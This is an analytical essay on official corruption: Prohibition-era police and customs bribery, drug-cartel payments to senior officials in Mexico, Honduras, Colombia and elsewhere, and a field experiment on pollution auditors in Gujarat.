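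Officers with unexplained wealth did not always lose their jobs. *Wright v. City of Philadelphia* (Taulane, 1929) describes a police captain who had been a sergeant for eighteen years, most recently on about $171 a month, and had eight children and no bank account. In June 1928, a few weeks after his promotion, he paid $7,000 in cash, more than three years' pay, for a certificate of deposit. He swore that the money was his savings and that he had carried it in his pocket for years because he distrusted banks. The grand jury did not believe him, but the city's Civil Service Commission found him not guilty and ordered his reinstatement with back pay. The director of public safety, who ran the police, then moved to demote him to patrolman. Judge Taulane ruled that the director could do this on his own judgement, and added that the captain's guilt or innocence was not before the court.

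Some of the money went to politicians. Monaghan had Matthew Patterson, a state legislator and the Republican leader of the city's 19th ward, arrested for extortion, bribery and conspiracy. Time reported a lawyer's testimony that Patterson had employed him to collect money "for campaign purposes". The lawyer said he had collected $12,195 in six months from a saloonkeeper, who had gathered it as protection fees from 20 speakeasies (illegal bars), or about $100 a month from each. The Democrats suggested that the Republicans might have raised $560,000 if all 48 wards had done the same, but the testimony concerned only one ward, and the Democrats were trying to win an election.

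Policemen took bribes from bootleggers and passed part of the money to ward politicians, who chose the police captains and protected officers' jobs. One policeman estimated that politicians also took a day's pay each month from all 7,000 policemen and firemen in the city. An honest captain would have reduced the income of both the policemen and the politicians, so neither group had much reason to want one.

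Arrests did little to disrupt this arrangement. Philadelphia police arrested 10,000 people in 1925 on charges of running a speakeasy, but only a few hundred received more than a light fine. The Wickersham Commission found a similar pattern in several federal courts, where prosecutors had so many liquor cases that they accepted guilty pleas to minor offences. A large bootlegger could treat the fines, like the bribes, as a business expense.

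In smaller places, neighbours' loyalty could help bootleggers as much as money. At Ecorse, near Detroit, local police sympathised with the men who brought liquor across the river and may have worked with them, according to the National Museum of the Great Lakes' *Rumrunning on the Detroit River* (1997). Rumrunners also served on the juries, and prosecutions from Ecorse succeeded only in federal courts.

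### Whether Prohibition caused the corruption

The Wickersham Commission blamed only part of this corruption on Prohibition. It noted that liquor regulation had involved much corruption before 1920 and that periods of corruption often follow wars. But it concluded that the corruption of the 1920s was "operating in a new and larger field" and was "more extensive". It attributed this to the profit in the trade, which paid for lavish bribes and tempted everyone who enforced the law.

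Philadelphia's police were corrupt long before Prohibition began in 1920. The Republican organisation used them to control the city's districts, and the journalist Lincoln Steffens called Philadelphia "corrupt and contented" in 1903. Annie Anderson, who co-wrote a book on the city's organised crime, writes in the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia that Prohibition worsened misconduct that was already established.

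The corruption also outlasted the ban. Forty years after repeal, the Pennsylvania Crime Commission's *Report on Police Corruption and the Quality of Law Enforcement in Philadelphia* (1974) presented evidence of "systematic patterns of corruption" after an eighteen-month investigation. The report referred to about 400 officers, according to Rogers (1975), a state judge who described it in a later case. Police corruption in Philadelphia clearly did not depend on a ban on alcohol, although illegal gambling and drugs still produced profits there.

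The federal services offer a better test because the customs service, the Coast Guard and the United States marshals (who carry out federal court orders) all existed before the ban, unlike the prohibition service. The Commission reported that corruption had appeared in services previously above suspicion. In many places a marshal or his assistants had protected illegal producers, although the public had trusted the marshals' efficiency until recently. The same institutions seem to have become more corrupt once the ban gave people a reason to bribe them.

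Other changes may explain part of this. The Coast Guard, for instance, took on some 3,000 men in 1925 to break up the line of liquor ships off the coast, and it may have recruited some of them carelessly. The Commission relied on court decisions, local surveys and the experience of officials, and gave no count of bribery before 1920 to compare with the later dismissals. Its phrase "more extensive" is therefore a judgement, though one made by people who had seen a great deal of evidence.

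Prohibition probably made much more money available for bribes and brought that money to federal services that had seldom been worth bribing. In cities like Philadelphia, politicians and policemen already had a system for collecting bribes.

### What the reform of 1927 achieved

Congress tried to improve the prohibition service with an act of March 1927, which brought its field staff under the civil service laws and required agents to qualify by examination. When the existing staff took the examination that April, 59% failed, and replacing the men who did not qualify took until the end of 1929. The result suggests that the staff had been chosen with little care, though it does not prove dishonesty, since the examination tested eligibility for the job. In the autumn of 1927 the service also began to train its agents in two-week courses. Until then even its key men had received no special training.

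Dismissals for cause fell from 197 in the year ending June 1928 to 98 the next year and 85 the year after. The staff grew over the same period, and the dismissal rate fell from 5.1 to 1.9 per 100 employees.

Some of this improvement was probably real. Agents were better paid and stayed longer than before, and they no longer owed their jobs as directly to politicians. The Commission also reported that federal prosecutors and judges had more confidence in them, which is useful evidence because it does not depend on how many corrupt agents the service caught.

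But the service may also have caught fewer of its corrupt agents. The Commission lists appointment dates for 2,278 people as of April 1930, and more than half of them had joined since the beginning of 1928. A new agent has had less time to make arrangements with bootleggers, but his superiors have also had less time to discover any he has made. The superiors were often new too. The 27 districts had 91 changes of administrator between April 1927 and July 1930, and in some districts administrators lasted only six months on average.

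The examination may also have lowered the count of dismissals for cause by removing dishonest agents before anyone could prove a case against them. An agent who left because he failed the examination would not normally be counted as dismissed for cause. Losing dishonest agents this way would improve the service, but the fall in dismissals would be misleading about when and how the improvement happened.

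The series had fallen sharply once before, from 182 in 1925 to 108 in 1926, and then immediately rose to 196. The fall after 1928 is more convincing because it lasted at least two years, but that is still a short period. The 14 customs inspectors at Detroit were arrested in December 1928, in the middle of the first year of that decline. The prohibition service's own figures could not show whether smugglers had found other people to bribe.

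The reform probably reduced bribery in the prohibition service, though perhaps by less than half. Yearly counts of complaints or internal investigations would help settle the question.

Civil service rules made it harder for politicians to place their friends in the prohibition service, but such rules can also protect officers suspected of corruption. In Philadelphia, the captain with $7,000 stayed in the police under similar rules because his director could demote him on suspicion but could not dismiss him unless the Civil Service Commission convicted him.

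### Special squads and outside investigators

Several of the period's successes came from investigators outside the force they were investigating. Prohibition agents caught Scriber, who worked for customs. The Hokitika Guardian reported that the arrests at Detroit followed an eight-month Treasury investigation. In Philadelphia, prohibition officials in Washington sent a unit of the federal tax service's intelligence branch to help the grand jury.

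The Wickersham Commission complained at length that customs, the Coast Guard and the prohibition service did not cooperate, and it wanted a single border force. A merger would have made patrols more efficient, but it might also have made bribery safer, because men are more willing to report members of a service they distrust than to report their own colleagues.

Setting up a special squad was not enough to stop corruption. In January 1924 Philadelphia put Smedley Butler, a Marine general, in charge of its police. He was an outsider and, by most accounts, honest. In his first year the police closed more than 2,500 speakeasies, up from 220 the year before. He also created an elite squad, Enforcement Unit No. 1, to deal with vice. But the mayor and the Republican organisation still controlled the city, and Butler left in December 1925 after repeated clashes with them.

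The squad survived him, and by 1928 policemen were paying as much as $1,000 to join it, Time reported. This was at least several months' pay for most officers, and they presumably expected to earn it back in bribes from bootleggers. Becker and Stigler's idea of selling an enforcer's job assumes instead that the buyer will live on his salary. Many of the 138 officers whom the grand jury found unfit had served in Unit No. 1. The squad's special authority over vice had probably made its members more worth bribing than ordinary policemen, and they still belonged to the same department.

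Mayor Harry Mackey tried a different remedy during the investigation, ordering about 4,800 officers transferred to new precincts without warning. Each captain had to report on conditions in his old precinct before he left, and his successor had a week to write his own report, so that the mayor could compare the two. A new captain had a reason to report what his predecessor had hidden, because he might otherwise take the blame for it. But all the captains came from the same police force, and one who had taken bribes could arrange for his successor to write a harmless report.

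The federal case against Al Capone, who led Chicago's most powerful bootlegging organisation, shows more clearly how investigators could work around bribed police. Federal officials had known about him for years. A confidential report of August 1927 in the Commission's papers mentions him several times under the alias Al Brown, according to Harvard Law School's *Stories from the Vault Series*. This knowledge did not help much while local authorities left him alone. *In re: Alphonse Capone* (Wilson, 1933), the report of the tax agent who led the investigation, states that city, county and state authorities had never seriously interfered with Capone, and that members of his organisation explained this by the large payments they made for protection.

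Tax law let the government prosecute Capone without relying on those authorities. The government had to prove that he had earned taxable income and evaded the tax on it. This was still difficult, because he had no bank account, kept no books and bought no property in his own name. Wilson began work in Chicago in May 1930 with tax agents from the local office and from Washington, New York and Brooklyn. They looked for people who had handled Capone's money and for records that others had kept.

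The government already had the most important record. In April 1926, after the murder of a state prosecutor, police raided a gambling house in Cicero, a suburb of Chicago, and took a ledger from its safe. It went to a federal tax agent, who filed it away because there was no tax case against Capone at the time. Several months into his investigation, Wilson found it by accident among papers that looked unimportant. The entries showed profits of about $588,000 in two years. Wilson's team compared the handwriting with that of people who had worked for Capone and identified Leslie Shumway, a former cashier. They found him in Miami in February 1931, after a four-month search, and he gave them their first direct evidence of Capone's taxable income.

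Informants told Wilson that Capone planned to have him and three other officials killed by gunmen from New York. Bribery also remained a threat throughout the case. When detectives from the county prosecutor's office joined a raid on the house in Cicero where Capone was hiding, he had just left. Wilson later learned that one of the detectives had sold Capone a warning. The tax agents kept Shumway's appearance before the grand jury so secret that the defence did not know he was a witness until he entered the courtroom.

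A few days before Capone's trial, the defence paid a large sum for the list of a hundred possible jurors before it became public, and Capone's associates set about bribing or influencing them. Federal agents heard of this from a confidential source. On the first day of the trial, Judge James Wilkerson replaced the entire list. When the gang then tried to send messages through the new jurors' families, he sequestered the jury until the trial was over.

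In October 1931 the jury convicted Capone only of tax offences, for evading tax for three years and failing to file returns for two others. The judge sentenced him to ten years in a federal penitentiary and then a year in the county jail, and fined him $50,000. The main evidence came from a ledger, a cashier and months of work on bank records and money transfers, although films and television later gave much of the credit to Eliot Ness and the "Untouchables", a squad of prohibition agents with a reputation for refusing bribes.

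A group of agents worked on the case against Capone's organisation almost continuously for about seventeen months, and the federal prosecutor in Chicago gave it priority over his other cases. President Hoover took a personal interest and received regular reports. The government could not have put this much effort into every bootlegger, and even here it needed some luck with the ledger. Wilson was describing his own success, so his account may leave out some of the mistakes.

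Besides Capone, the people Wilson lists as convicted or pleading guilty were leading figures in the organisation, such as Jack Guzik and Frank Nitto. He lists none of the officials who had taken its money. Tax cases could remove a man who paid bribes, but the people he had paid could keep their jobs and sell protection to his successor. Taxing bootleggers was also unpopular. The Wickersham Commission reported that it looked to many citizens as if the government was recognising or even licensing the business.

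## What trials and inquiries show about drug money and captured governments

Prosecutors in later drug cases sometimes pursued the officials who had taken the money, unlike the investigators in the Capone case. The trials showed what traffickers bought from officials far more senior than a customs inspector. Many of the trials took place in the United States, the destination for much of the cocaine, although the officials worked in the countries that produced or carried it.

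| Country | Main role in the trade | Highest level the money reportedly reached | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | Produces opium | Local officials and eradication teams | Official inquiry |
| Mexico | Carries cocaine, produces heroin and synthetic drugs | Cabinet ministers | Convictions in Mexico and the United States, one case dropped |
| Colombia | Produces cocaine | A winning presidential campaign | Aides jailed, president cleared by Congress |
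| Honduras | Carries cocaine | President | US conviction in 2024, pardon in 2025 |
| Venezuela | Carries cocaine | President (alleged) | US trial due in June 2027 |
| Bolivia | Produces coca and cocaine | The whole government, through a coup | Convictions in Bolivia and the United States |

### Local officials and a state government

Afghanistan grew most of the world's opium during the two decades in which the United States supported its government. Eradication teams destroyed poppy fields with tractors or sticks, and a farmer could lose most of a year's income in an afternoon. The US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction reviewed the campaign in *Counternarcotics* (2018) and found that farmers with money or political connections could often keep the teams away, so the destruction fell mainly on people who had neither. The payments were small, local and numerous, and nobody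 has a reliable total. A corrupt team could still report a respectable area of destroyed poppy by destroying other farmers' fields.

In Nayarit, a small state on Mexico's Pacific coast, one deal covered the whole state police. ProPublica obtained summaries of US interviews with Edgar Veytia, the state's former attorney general. Another former official said that Roberto Sandoval, while still mayor of the state capital, offered to let the Beltrán Leyva brothers, who led a large trafficking organisation, operate freely if they helped finance his campaign for governor and kept their violence to a minimum.

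After Sandoval became governor in 2011, the state police pursued the brothers' main rival, the Sinaloa Cartel, and left the brothers' men alone. A smaller gang, led by a man known as H-2, later inherited the arrangement. Veytia said the gang paid him between 1.5 and 2 million pesos a month, more than $100,000, and that he passed most of it to police commanders, judges and others. H-2 could therefore reach many enforcers through one man.

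But the deal protected him only from the state's own forces. The federal police, the army and the marines could still act against him, and his rivals could pay them to do so. H-2 also wanted allies in the national government.

A US drug task force in Las Vegas had been intercepting Veytia's phones for almost a year when federal agents arrested him at the border in 2017. He talked to investigators for more than 100 hours and received a 20-year sentence. Mexican authorities arrested Sandoval on corruption charges in 2021.

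### Mexico's national enforcers

General Jesús Gutiérrez Rebollo had run Mexico's anti-drug agency for less than three months when the government arrested him in February 1997. Officials in Washington had praised his "unquestioned integrity", but a Mexican court later convicted him of taking bribes from Amado Carrillo Fuentes, head of the Juárez cartel. The general had made real arrests, but they had tended to hurt Carrillo's rivals. He came under suspicion after moving into an apartment that was too expensive for his salary, and the apartment led investigators to Carrillo's associates. Any total for the bribes is less well documented than the apartment. He denied the charges and accused other senior officials of links to traffickers.

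Genaro García Luna was more powerful. He headed Mexico's federal investigative agency from 2001, and from 2006 to 2012 he was secretary of public security, in charge of the federal police and prisons. US prosecutors alleged that the Sinaloa Cartel paid him about $274 million over those years, according to The Intercept's *Trial of Mexico's Former Top Cop Neglected U.S. Role in War on Drugs* (2023). Jesús Zambada, a former cartel leader, put the cartel's revenue from cocaine alone at over $3 billion, according to Vice's *El Chapo's Inside Man Was America's Closest Partner in Mexico*. If that was a yearly figure, the alleged bribes, which averaged around $23 million a year, were less than 1% of it.

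Another former trafficker, Sergio Villarreal, testified that cartel members pooled money for García Luna and his senior officers. In return, the agency helped the cartel fight its rivals and gave its men uniforms, credentials and vehicles. Zambada testified that he and the cartel's lawyer delivered two payments, of $3 million and $2 million, when the cartel learned that García Luna was about to join the cabinet.

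These accusations became public in 2018 at the New York trial of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the cartel's best-known leader. US agents arrested García Luna in Dallas the next year, and a Brooklyn jury convicted him on all five counts in February 2023. The judge sentenced him to 38 years and three months, as Expansión Política's *Departamento de Justicia de EU pide rechazar apelación de García Luna* (2026) reports.

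### The dropped case against Salvador Cienfuegos

General Salvador Cienfuegos Zepeda became Mexico's defence minister in 2012. The case against him grew out of the Las Vegas investigation of H-2. In December 2015, agents read messages in which H-2's lieutenant described a trip to Mexico City to meet a "godfather". He said a convoy took him to the ministry of defence, and that he then had dinner with an officer he recognised from television. He gave the officer's name as "Salbador Sinfuego Sepeda". The officer apparently promised that neither soldiers nor marines would come after H-2. A month later, H-2's brother sent a picture of a televised news conference and identified a man in it as the godfather. The agents found footage of the event, which showed Cienfuegos with other ministers.

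Over the following months, someone the lieutenant called "Zepeda" repeatedly asked the gang for money, saying he had to share it with others in the government. ProPublica gives no total for the payments.

US agents arrested Cienfuegos at Los Angeles airport in October 2020. Mexico's government was furious and threatened to stop cooperating against traffickers. In November the Justice Department dropped the charges, saying that "foreign policy considerations" outweighed its interest in prosecuting him, according to Michigan Public's *He was the head of Mexico's FBI*.

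The chief prosecutor in Brooklyn told the court that the department had no doubts about the strength of its evidence, but some officials did. Marines had killed H-2 and his lieutenant in 2017, so the best evidence was, in one official's words, "messages between two dead people". Prosecutors had found no solid evidence of great wealth, and at first they could not be sure that Cienfuegos had dealt with the gang directly. They later found at least two traffickers who described meeting him. An aide or an impostor using the minister's name could explain some of the messages, though the visit to the ministry would have been hard to stage.

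Mexican prosecutors took over the case and cleared Cienfuegos in January 2021. They do not appear to have questioned his key aides, and they did not interview H-2's brother, who was in jail. President López Obrador accused the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) of fabricating the charges. Cienfuegos's lawyer says the United States should never have charged him and he remains innocent under American law.

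### Presidents and their campaigns

In Colombia, a major cocaine producer, drug money went into a presidential election. Ernesto Samper won the presidency in June 1994, and within days recordings emerged in which leaders of the Cali cartel discussed contributions to his campaign. Investigators later put the sum at about $6 million. The prosecutor general, Alfonso Valdivieso, jailed the campaign treasurer, Santiago Medina, and the campaign manager, Fernando Botero, who had become defence minister. Both said that Samper had known about the money. Samper replied that if any had come in, it was without his knowledge. The House of Representatives voted 111 to 43 in June 1996 to close the case against him, while prosecutors were also investigating several members of Congress over cartel money.

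The cartel's leaders wanted lenient surrender terms and no extradition to the United States. They may have got less than they hoped, since Samper's government arrested most of them in 1995 under heavy American pressure.

Honduras is mainly a transit country for cocaine going north. Juan Orlando Hernández was its president from 2014 to 2022, and US prosecutors said drug money had paid for his rise since about 2004. The Los Angeles Times' *Honduran ex-president on trial in New York* describes two of the alleged payments. Hernández allegedly asked one trafficker for $1.6 million to support his first winning presidential campaign and other candidates of his party. Guzmán allegedly gave $1 million to Hernández's brother Tony, a legislator, in return for promised safe passage for the Sinaloa Cartel's shipments.

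Prosecutors said that traffickers received police escorts for their cocaine and information that helped them evade the authorities. According to WOLA, a research and advocacy group in Washington, Hernández also allegedly used the attorney general's office against competing traffickers. The same office refused to investigate Tony.

The case against President Hernández grew out of the case against his brother, Tony. Alexander Ardón, a mayor and drug trafficker, surrendered to the DEA in 2019 and testified against Tony that October. He later testified against Hernández. A Manhattan jury convicted Hernández in March 2024, and the judge sentenced him to 45 years in prison.

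Testifying in his own defence, Hernández said that he had never found out that Tony was a trafficker and had asked the attorney general to investigate him. He has always maintained that the traffickers accused him in revenge for extraditing them to the United States. Some of the witnesses did have a grudge against him, and Ernst, in *Hernández Conviction in Manhattan Spatters National Party and Ruling Party Libre*, notes that the court saw no proof of some of the alleged payments. But the extraditions also fit the prosecution's case, since a president who protects some traffickers has a reason to get rid of their competitors. A general called by the defence damaged Hernández's case further by testifying that he had warned Hernández about Tony's meetings with traffickers before he became president.

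Hernández left prison in December 2025 after President Trump pardoned him. The pardon did not settle whether the witnesses had told the truth. Trump said that people he greatly respected had told him Hernández had been treated harshly and unfairly, and he called the case a set-up by the Biden administration. Hernández had also claimed political persecution. The arrest and trial took place under President Biden, but Ardón first described the bribes in court in October 2019, during Trump's first term.

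No US court has yet tested similar accusations against Nicolás Maduro, who became president of Venezuela in 2013. American forces seized him and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas in January 2026 and took them to New York, where both pleaded not guilty. The indictment alleges that Maduro and others used government power for decades to help move cocaine towards the United States, according to Newsmax's *Maduro Arraigned in NYC as 92-Year-Old Judge Takes High-Profile Case* (2026). It also alleges that he sold diplomatic passports as foreign minister. His lawyers treat all the alleged acts as official business, as Orinoco Tribune's *US Judge Seals Parts of President Maduro's Sovereign Immunity Filing* explains.

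They argue that Maduro is immune for this reason and because he was head of state when the Americans seized him. Prosecutors answer that the United States has not recognised him as president since January 2019 and that Venezuela has not claimed immunity for him. Dodge (2026), in *U.S. Government Responds to Maduro's Immunity Arguments*, expects the defence to struggle. The court had not ruled by 1 December 2026 and planned to hear the arguments on 17 December, according to The Rio Times' *US Prosecutors Say Maduro Has No Immunity* (2026). UA.News' *New York prosecutors reject Maduro immunity claims* reports that the trial is due to start on 14 June 2027.

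Traffickers helped to install a government in Bolivia. General Luis García Meza seized power in July 1980, before the winner of that year's election could take office. Roberto Suárez, the country's leading cocaine trafficker, and others had helped to finance what became known as the cocaine coup. Colonel Luis Arce Gómez became interior minister and so controlled the police who were supposed to stop the trade. Published figures for the traffickers' contribution vary widely, and none is reliable.

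The officers also wanted to keep the left out of power, and they might have attempted a coup even without drug money. The regime's link to cocaine soon became notorious. The United States withheld aid, and García Meza fell in August 1981. Bolivia's supreme court convicted him in 1993 of crimes committed under his rule. Arce Gómez went to the United States in 1989 to face trial, and a jury there convicted him of cocaine offences.

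### What the traffickers bought

A warning is probably the easiest to supply of the services that traffickers bought, because it takes one message and the official can otherwise go on doing his job well. It can also get people killed. In August 2016 "Zepeda" told the Nayarit gang that the Americans had witnesses under protection who were incriminating H-2. The gang soon threatened to kill Cristian Aranda, its main distributor in southern California. US agents telephoned to warn him, but he was murdered days later.

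Action against a rival gang looks like honest police work. Gutiérrez Rebollo and Sandoval could both point to real successes. A government that judged them by the number of arrests would have been pleased, and could have noticed a problem only by checking which gang the prisoners belonged to.

Safe passage requires help from more people, because a shipment may have to get past many enforcers. According to testimony at García Luna's trial, uniformed federal officers unloaded cocaine from planes at Mexico City's airport. ProPublica reports that Mario Villanueva, a Mexican governor, charged $500,000 for drug shipments through his state on the Yucatán Peninsula.

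A cartel that has bribed a minister can avoid many of these smaller payments, because the minister can put cooperative officers in charge of an airport or a border crossing, and those officers can give orders to everyone below them. The $5 million that Zambada described would make sense as an early payment for influence over such appointments.

Protection from extradition has to come from the top of a government. Fabio Lobo, the son of Hernández's predecessor, testified that the Cachiros, a trafficking family, had contributed to his father's campaign and that his father protected them from extradition. Traffickers value this protection because extradition takes them away from the guards and judges they can bribe or threaten at home.

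### Protection rackets and their collapse

Richard Snyder and Angélica Durán-Martínez (2009), in *Does illegality breed violence?*, call an arrangement like the one in Nayarit a state-sponsored protection racket. Officials leave a trafficker alone, or enforce the law only against his rivals, in exchange for a share of his profits. Each side has to trust the other to keep the bargain, which is easier when one party or agency controls the police in an area and its officials expect to stay in their jobs. An officer can offer little protection if he may be transferred next month or if another force can make the same arrests.

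Snyder and Durán-Martínez argue that violence rose in Mexico because traffickers lost reliable official protection. One party, the PRI, governed the country for most of the twentieth century, and traffickers could buy protection from a small number of federal officials. In the 1990s, the government reorganised its federal police and prosecutors, and opposition parties won control of more states. Officials could no longer guarantee protection, so traffickers needed gunmen to defend their routes. They also had more reason to attack rivals, who had lost their protectors too.

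Events in Nayarit fit much of this account. The violence began to fall after the state police took the Beltrán Leyva side. As it worsened again, Sandoval decided that H-2's gang was out of control. Veytia told investigators that he arranged a meeting with H-2 in February 2017 so that marines could seize him. The marines killed H-2, and the Jalisco New Generation Cartel took over the territory almost at once.

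A fall in violence can therefore mean that one gang has bought the police. The racket still does harm, and Veytia admitted to torturing rival traffickers for the gang. A government that breaks up a racket has to be ready for the fighting that may follow, or voters may reasonably conclude that the corrupt officials kept them safer. Pulejo and Querubín's finding that better-paid Mexican politicians suffered more attacks raises a similar difficulty.

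### When refusing can cost an official his life

A threat of murder makes honesty dangerous, as in the model of bribes combined with threats, but it can also control an official who already takes bribes. At García Luna's trial, a cartel accountant produced ledgers showing payments to men who had kidnapped García Luna from a highway in daylight. Another witness said the kidnapping was meant to remind him that "anything is possible". An official threatened in this way might be unable to stop taking the money or to take a rival's instead.

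Traffickers also threaten families, which can make bribes unnecessary. After marines killed Arturo Beltrán Leyva in 2009, his organisation murdered relatives of a marine who had died in the operation. In October 2019, a Mexican army unit caught one of Guzmán's sons in Culiacán and had to hold him at a house while it waited for a warrant. Gunmen besieged the city and threatened a group of military families, and the president ordered the army to release him.

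Colombia's Medellín cartel used murder to fight extradition. Its victims included a justice minister in 1984 and a leading presidential candidate in 1989. Colombia's 1991 constitution banned the extradition of Colombian citizens, which gave the traffickers much of what they had fought for.

An official who receives such a threat also has to consider what refusing would achieve. If his colleagues have given in, he may die without stopping a single shipment. He could resign, but a more willing person might take his place. Colombia let some judges work anonymously, which made them harder to find and kill. Anonymity also made it harder for defendants to tell whether a judge was biased or had taken money.

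### How far to trust cooperating witnesses

Few honest people witness a trafficker bribing a minister, so prosecutors rely on testimony from other offenders. In the United States, if a defendant pleads guilty and gives useful evidence, prosecutors may write a letter to the judge, who may then shorten his sentence considerably. Veytia received his 20-year sentence without such a letter. A witness has the most to offer prosecutors if he can accuse someone important, which gives him a motive to exaggerate or lie.

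The García Luna trial depended heavily on cooperating witnesses. Prosecutors called more than 25 witnesses, including nine key cooperators, according to El Diario de Sonora's *EE.UU. pide desestimar apelación de Genaro García Luna y defiende sentencia de 38 años* (2026). Vice reports that the prosecutors had no text messages, recorded calls or emails, and no evidence of hidden bank accounts. García Luna's wife testified that the couple had bought their property in Mexico legitimately.

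The defence called the whole case hearsay, meaning evidence of what somebody else said outside the courtroom, but only some of it was. Veytia, for example, repeated what his governor had told him about a meeting with García Luna. But Zambada said he had watched García Luna collect bags of money. The better objection to Zambada's eyewitness testimony is that he was hoping for a shorter sentence.

Zambada was also one of three former cartel leaders who said they were present at payments in a safe house, a French restaurant and a car wash. That three of them said so makes the accusation more believable, unless they copied or coordinated their stories. García Luna's appeal claims that at least four witnesses lied and that prosecutors withheld evidence, according to Latin Times' *Genaro García Luna's Attorneys Request Hearing to Defend Appeal in Corruption Case*. Prosecutors reply that the witnesses'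 mistakes about dates were harmless lapses of memory. They also say that someone tried to bribe inmates at García Luna's Brooklyn jail to claim, falsely, that the witnesses had coordinated their testimony. Their evidence of the bribery attempt includes recordings and a written script.

The appeals court scheduled oral argument for the second week of November 2026, according to Infobae's *Ya hay nueva fecha para audiencia para Genaro García Luna en Nueva York* (2026). The court could uphold the conviction or order a new trial.

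Veytia's testimony poses a particular difficulty because one of the US government's own agencies had called him unreliable. He had accused Mexican marines, trusted partners of the DEA, of executing H-2. The DEA disputed this, and by 2019 Justice Department officials had concluded that they could no longer put him on the stand. Prosecutors still called him to testify against García Luna in 2023. They may have had good reasons, and other evidence had supported much of his account of the marines.

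Jurors in Hernández's case saw more records from the time, including drug ledgers containing his initials and text messages from 2014 between Fabio Lobo and Devis Rivera, a leader of the Cachiros. Rivera was secretly working for the DEA by then and could choose his words accordingly, but Lobo presumably did not know this. Lobo's messages are in some ways more convincing than his testimony, because he wrote them before he had a sentence to reduce by helping prosecutors. He had denied in an earlier interview that his father took traffickers' money, but he had a motive to protect his father then.

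The messages about Cienfuegos were better evidence in this respect because H-2 and his lieutenant did not know that agents were reading them. The Cienfuegos case never reached a jury, though, and the case that sent García Luna to prison included no intercepted messages.

Some accusations made in court are much weaker than these. At Guzmán's trial, a trafficker said that his boss had spoken of paying $100 million to President Enrique Peña Nieto. Peña Nieto denied it, and the jury did not have to decide whether it was true, because only Guzmán was on trial. Judges also limit what trials cover. At García Luna's trial, the judge excluded evidence about his life after 2012 and stopped the defense lawyer from pursuing an alleged payment to López Obrador's 2006 campaign. López Obrador denied receiving the money.

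### Prosecution in another country

A foreign court can help when an official has too much influence over the courts at home. Honduras's attorney general would not investigate Tony Hernández, but a New York jury convicted him. For a similar reason, prosecutors of the rumrunners at Ecorse succeeded only in federal court.

A foreign government has to get custody of an official before it can try him, so one who stays at home and keeps his job is usually safe from trial there. Veytia and Cienfuegos travelled to the United States, and García Luna had moved there. Honduras extradited Hernández within three months of the end of his presidency. Maduro was still in power, and it took a military raid to bring him to New York.

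Foreign governments also have other interests to weigh. The DEA's head of intelligence said publicly in 2009 that the agency suspected García Luna of ties to organised crime, but the United States kept working with him until he left office in 2012. It also supported Hernández's governments while its own investigators were looking into his links to traffickers. Foreign prosecutions can fail without bribery. Attorney General William Barr ended the Cienfuegos case because he thought it was not worth losing Mexico's cooperation, and Trump freed Hernández with a pardon.

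Barr kept little of the cooperation he wanted. Mexico restricted the work of US agents, delayed their visas and disbanded a police unit that had worked with them. "We paid the price and got nothing", one DEA agent told ProPublica. Even after a successful prosecution, traffickers still have money to bribe other officials. Witnesses at the Hernández trial said they had bribed members of all three major Honduran parties, including Carlos Zelaya, brother-in-law of the new president, Xiomara Castro. Zelaya denied it.

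### Drug money or weak institutions

If the juries were right, these cases show that drug money can reach a cabinet minister or a president. They can't show how often it does, because the officials on trial were mostly people whom the United States wanted to prosecute and was able to arrest. The DEA's office in Mexico City once listed 35 Mexican officials as possible targets and settled on about 20 as promising, but these were only suspects, and nobody has a list of the officials who turned the money down.

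The trials also do not show how much of the damage came from drug money and how much from institutions that were already weak. Witnesses accused presidents of both Colombia and Honduras of accepting traffickers' money for their campaigns. Colombia's own prosecutor jailed a serving president's closest aides. In Honduras, Congress had twice elected the attorney general through irregular procedures, and his office protected the president's brother. Drug money reached the top of politics in both countries but met more resistance in Colombia.

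Costa Rica is a closer comparison with Honduras because it lies on the same cocaine route, and traffickers have sent large shipments through its waters and ports. But it abolished its army in the late 1940s and has long had stronger courts. In 2009 those courts convicted a former president, Rafael Ángel Calderón, of corruption over a medical equipment contract. No court has found that traffickers controlled its presidency. This suggests that large amounts of cocaine can pass through a country without traffickers gaining control of its government.

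The comparison is limited because Costa Rica is also richer than Honduras and did not have a coup in 2009. Costa Rica's institutions have not kept drug money out altogether. In June 2025, Costa Rican police arrested Celso Gamboa, a former security minister and Supreme Court judge, at the request of the United States, which accuses him of trafficking cocaine. Institutions can also weaken as drug money arrives. Hernández gained enough influence over the Honduran Supreme Court to win permission to run for a second term, which the constitution prohibited. If drug money helped bring him to power, as the jury evidently believed, it also helped weaken the courts that failed to stop him.

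## What statistics and field experiments show about reducing bribery

A court trial can show that an official took money, but not whether better pay or more audits would have stopped him. Researchers have tested these measures mostly in routine administration, where the bribes are small and a government may let researchers change the rules.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

One of the clearest experiments took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, many plants there that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, who visits three times a year to measure what comes out of their chimneys and drains. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

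*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a plant could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300. The average fee was about $480, although an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around $800. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported. The fee was lawful, and an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work. This is closer to capture than to bribery, though a plant could also make payment depend on what the report said.

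The researchers worked with the state regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two regions. They chose about half at random and changed four things for those plants:

- The research team assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck one in five of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

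The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of these plants without warning, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just under the limit. They put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the rechecks put only 19% there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

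The new rules reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors evidently still lowered their figures, since 39% of the particle readings they reported at these plants fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

Pollution also fell at the plants under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, their average readings were lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and it shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

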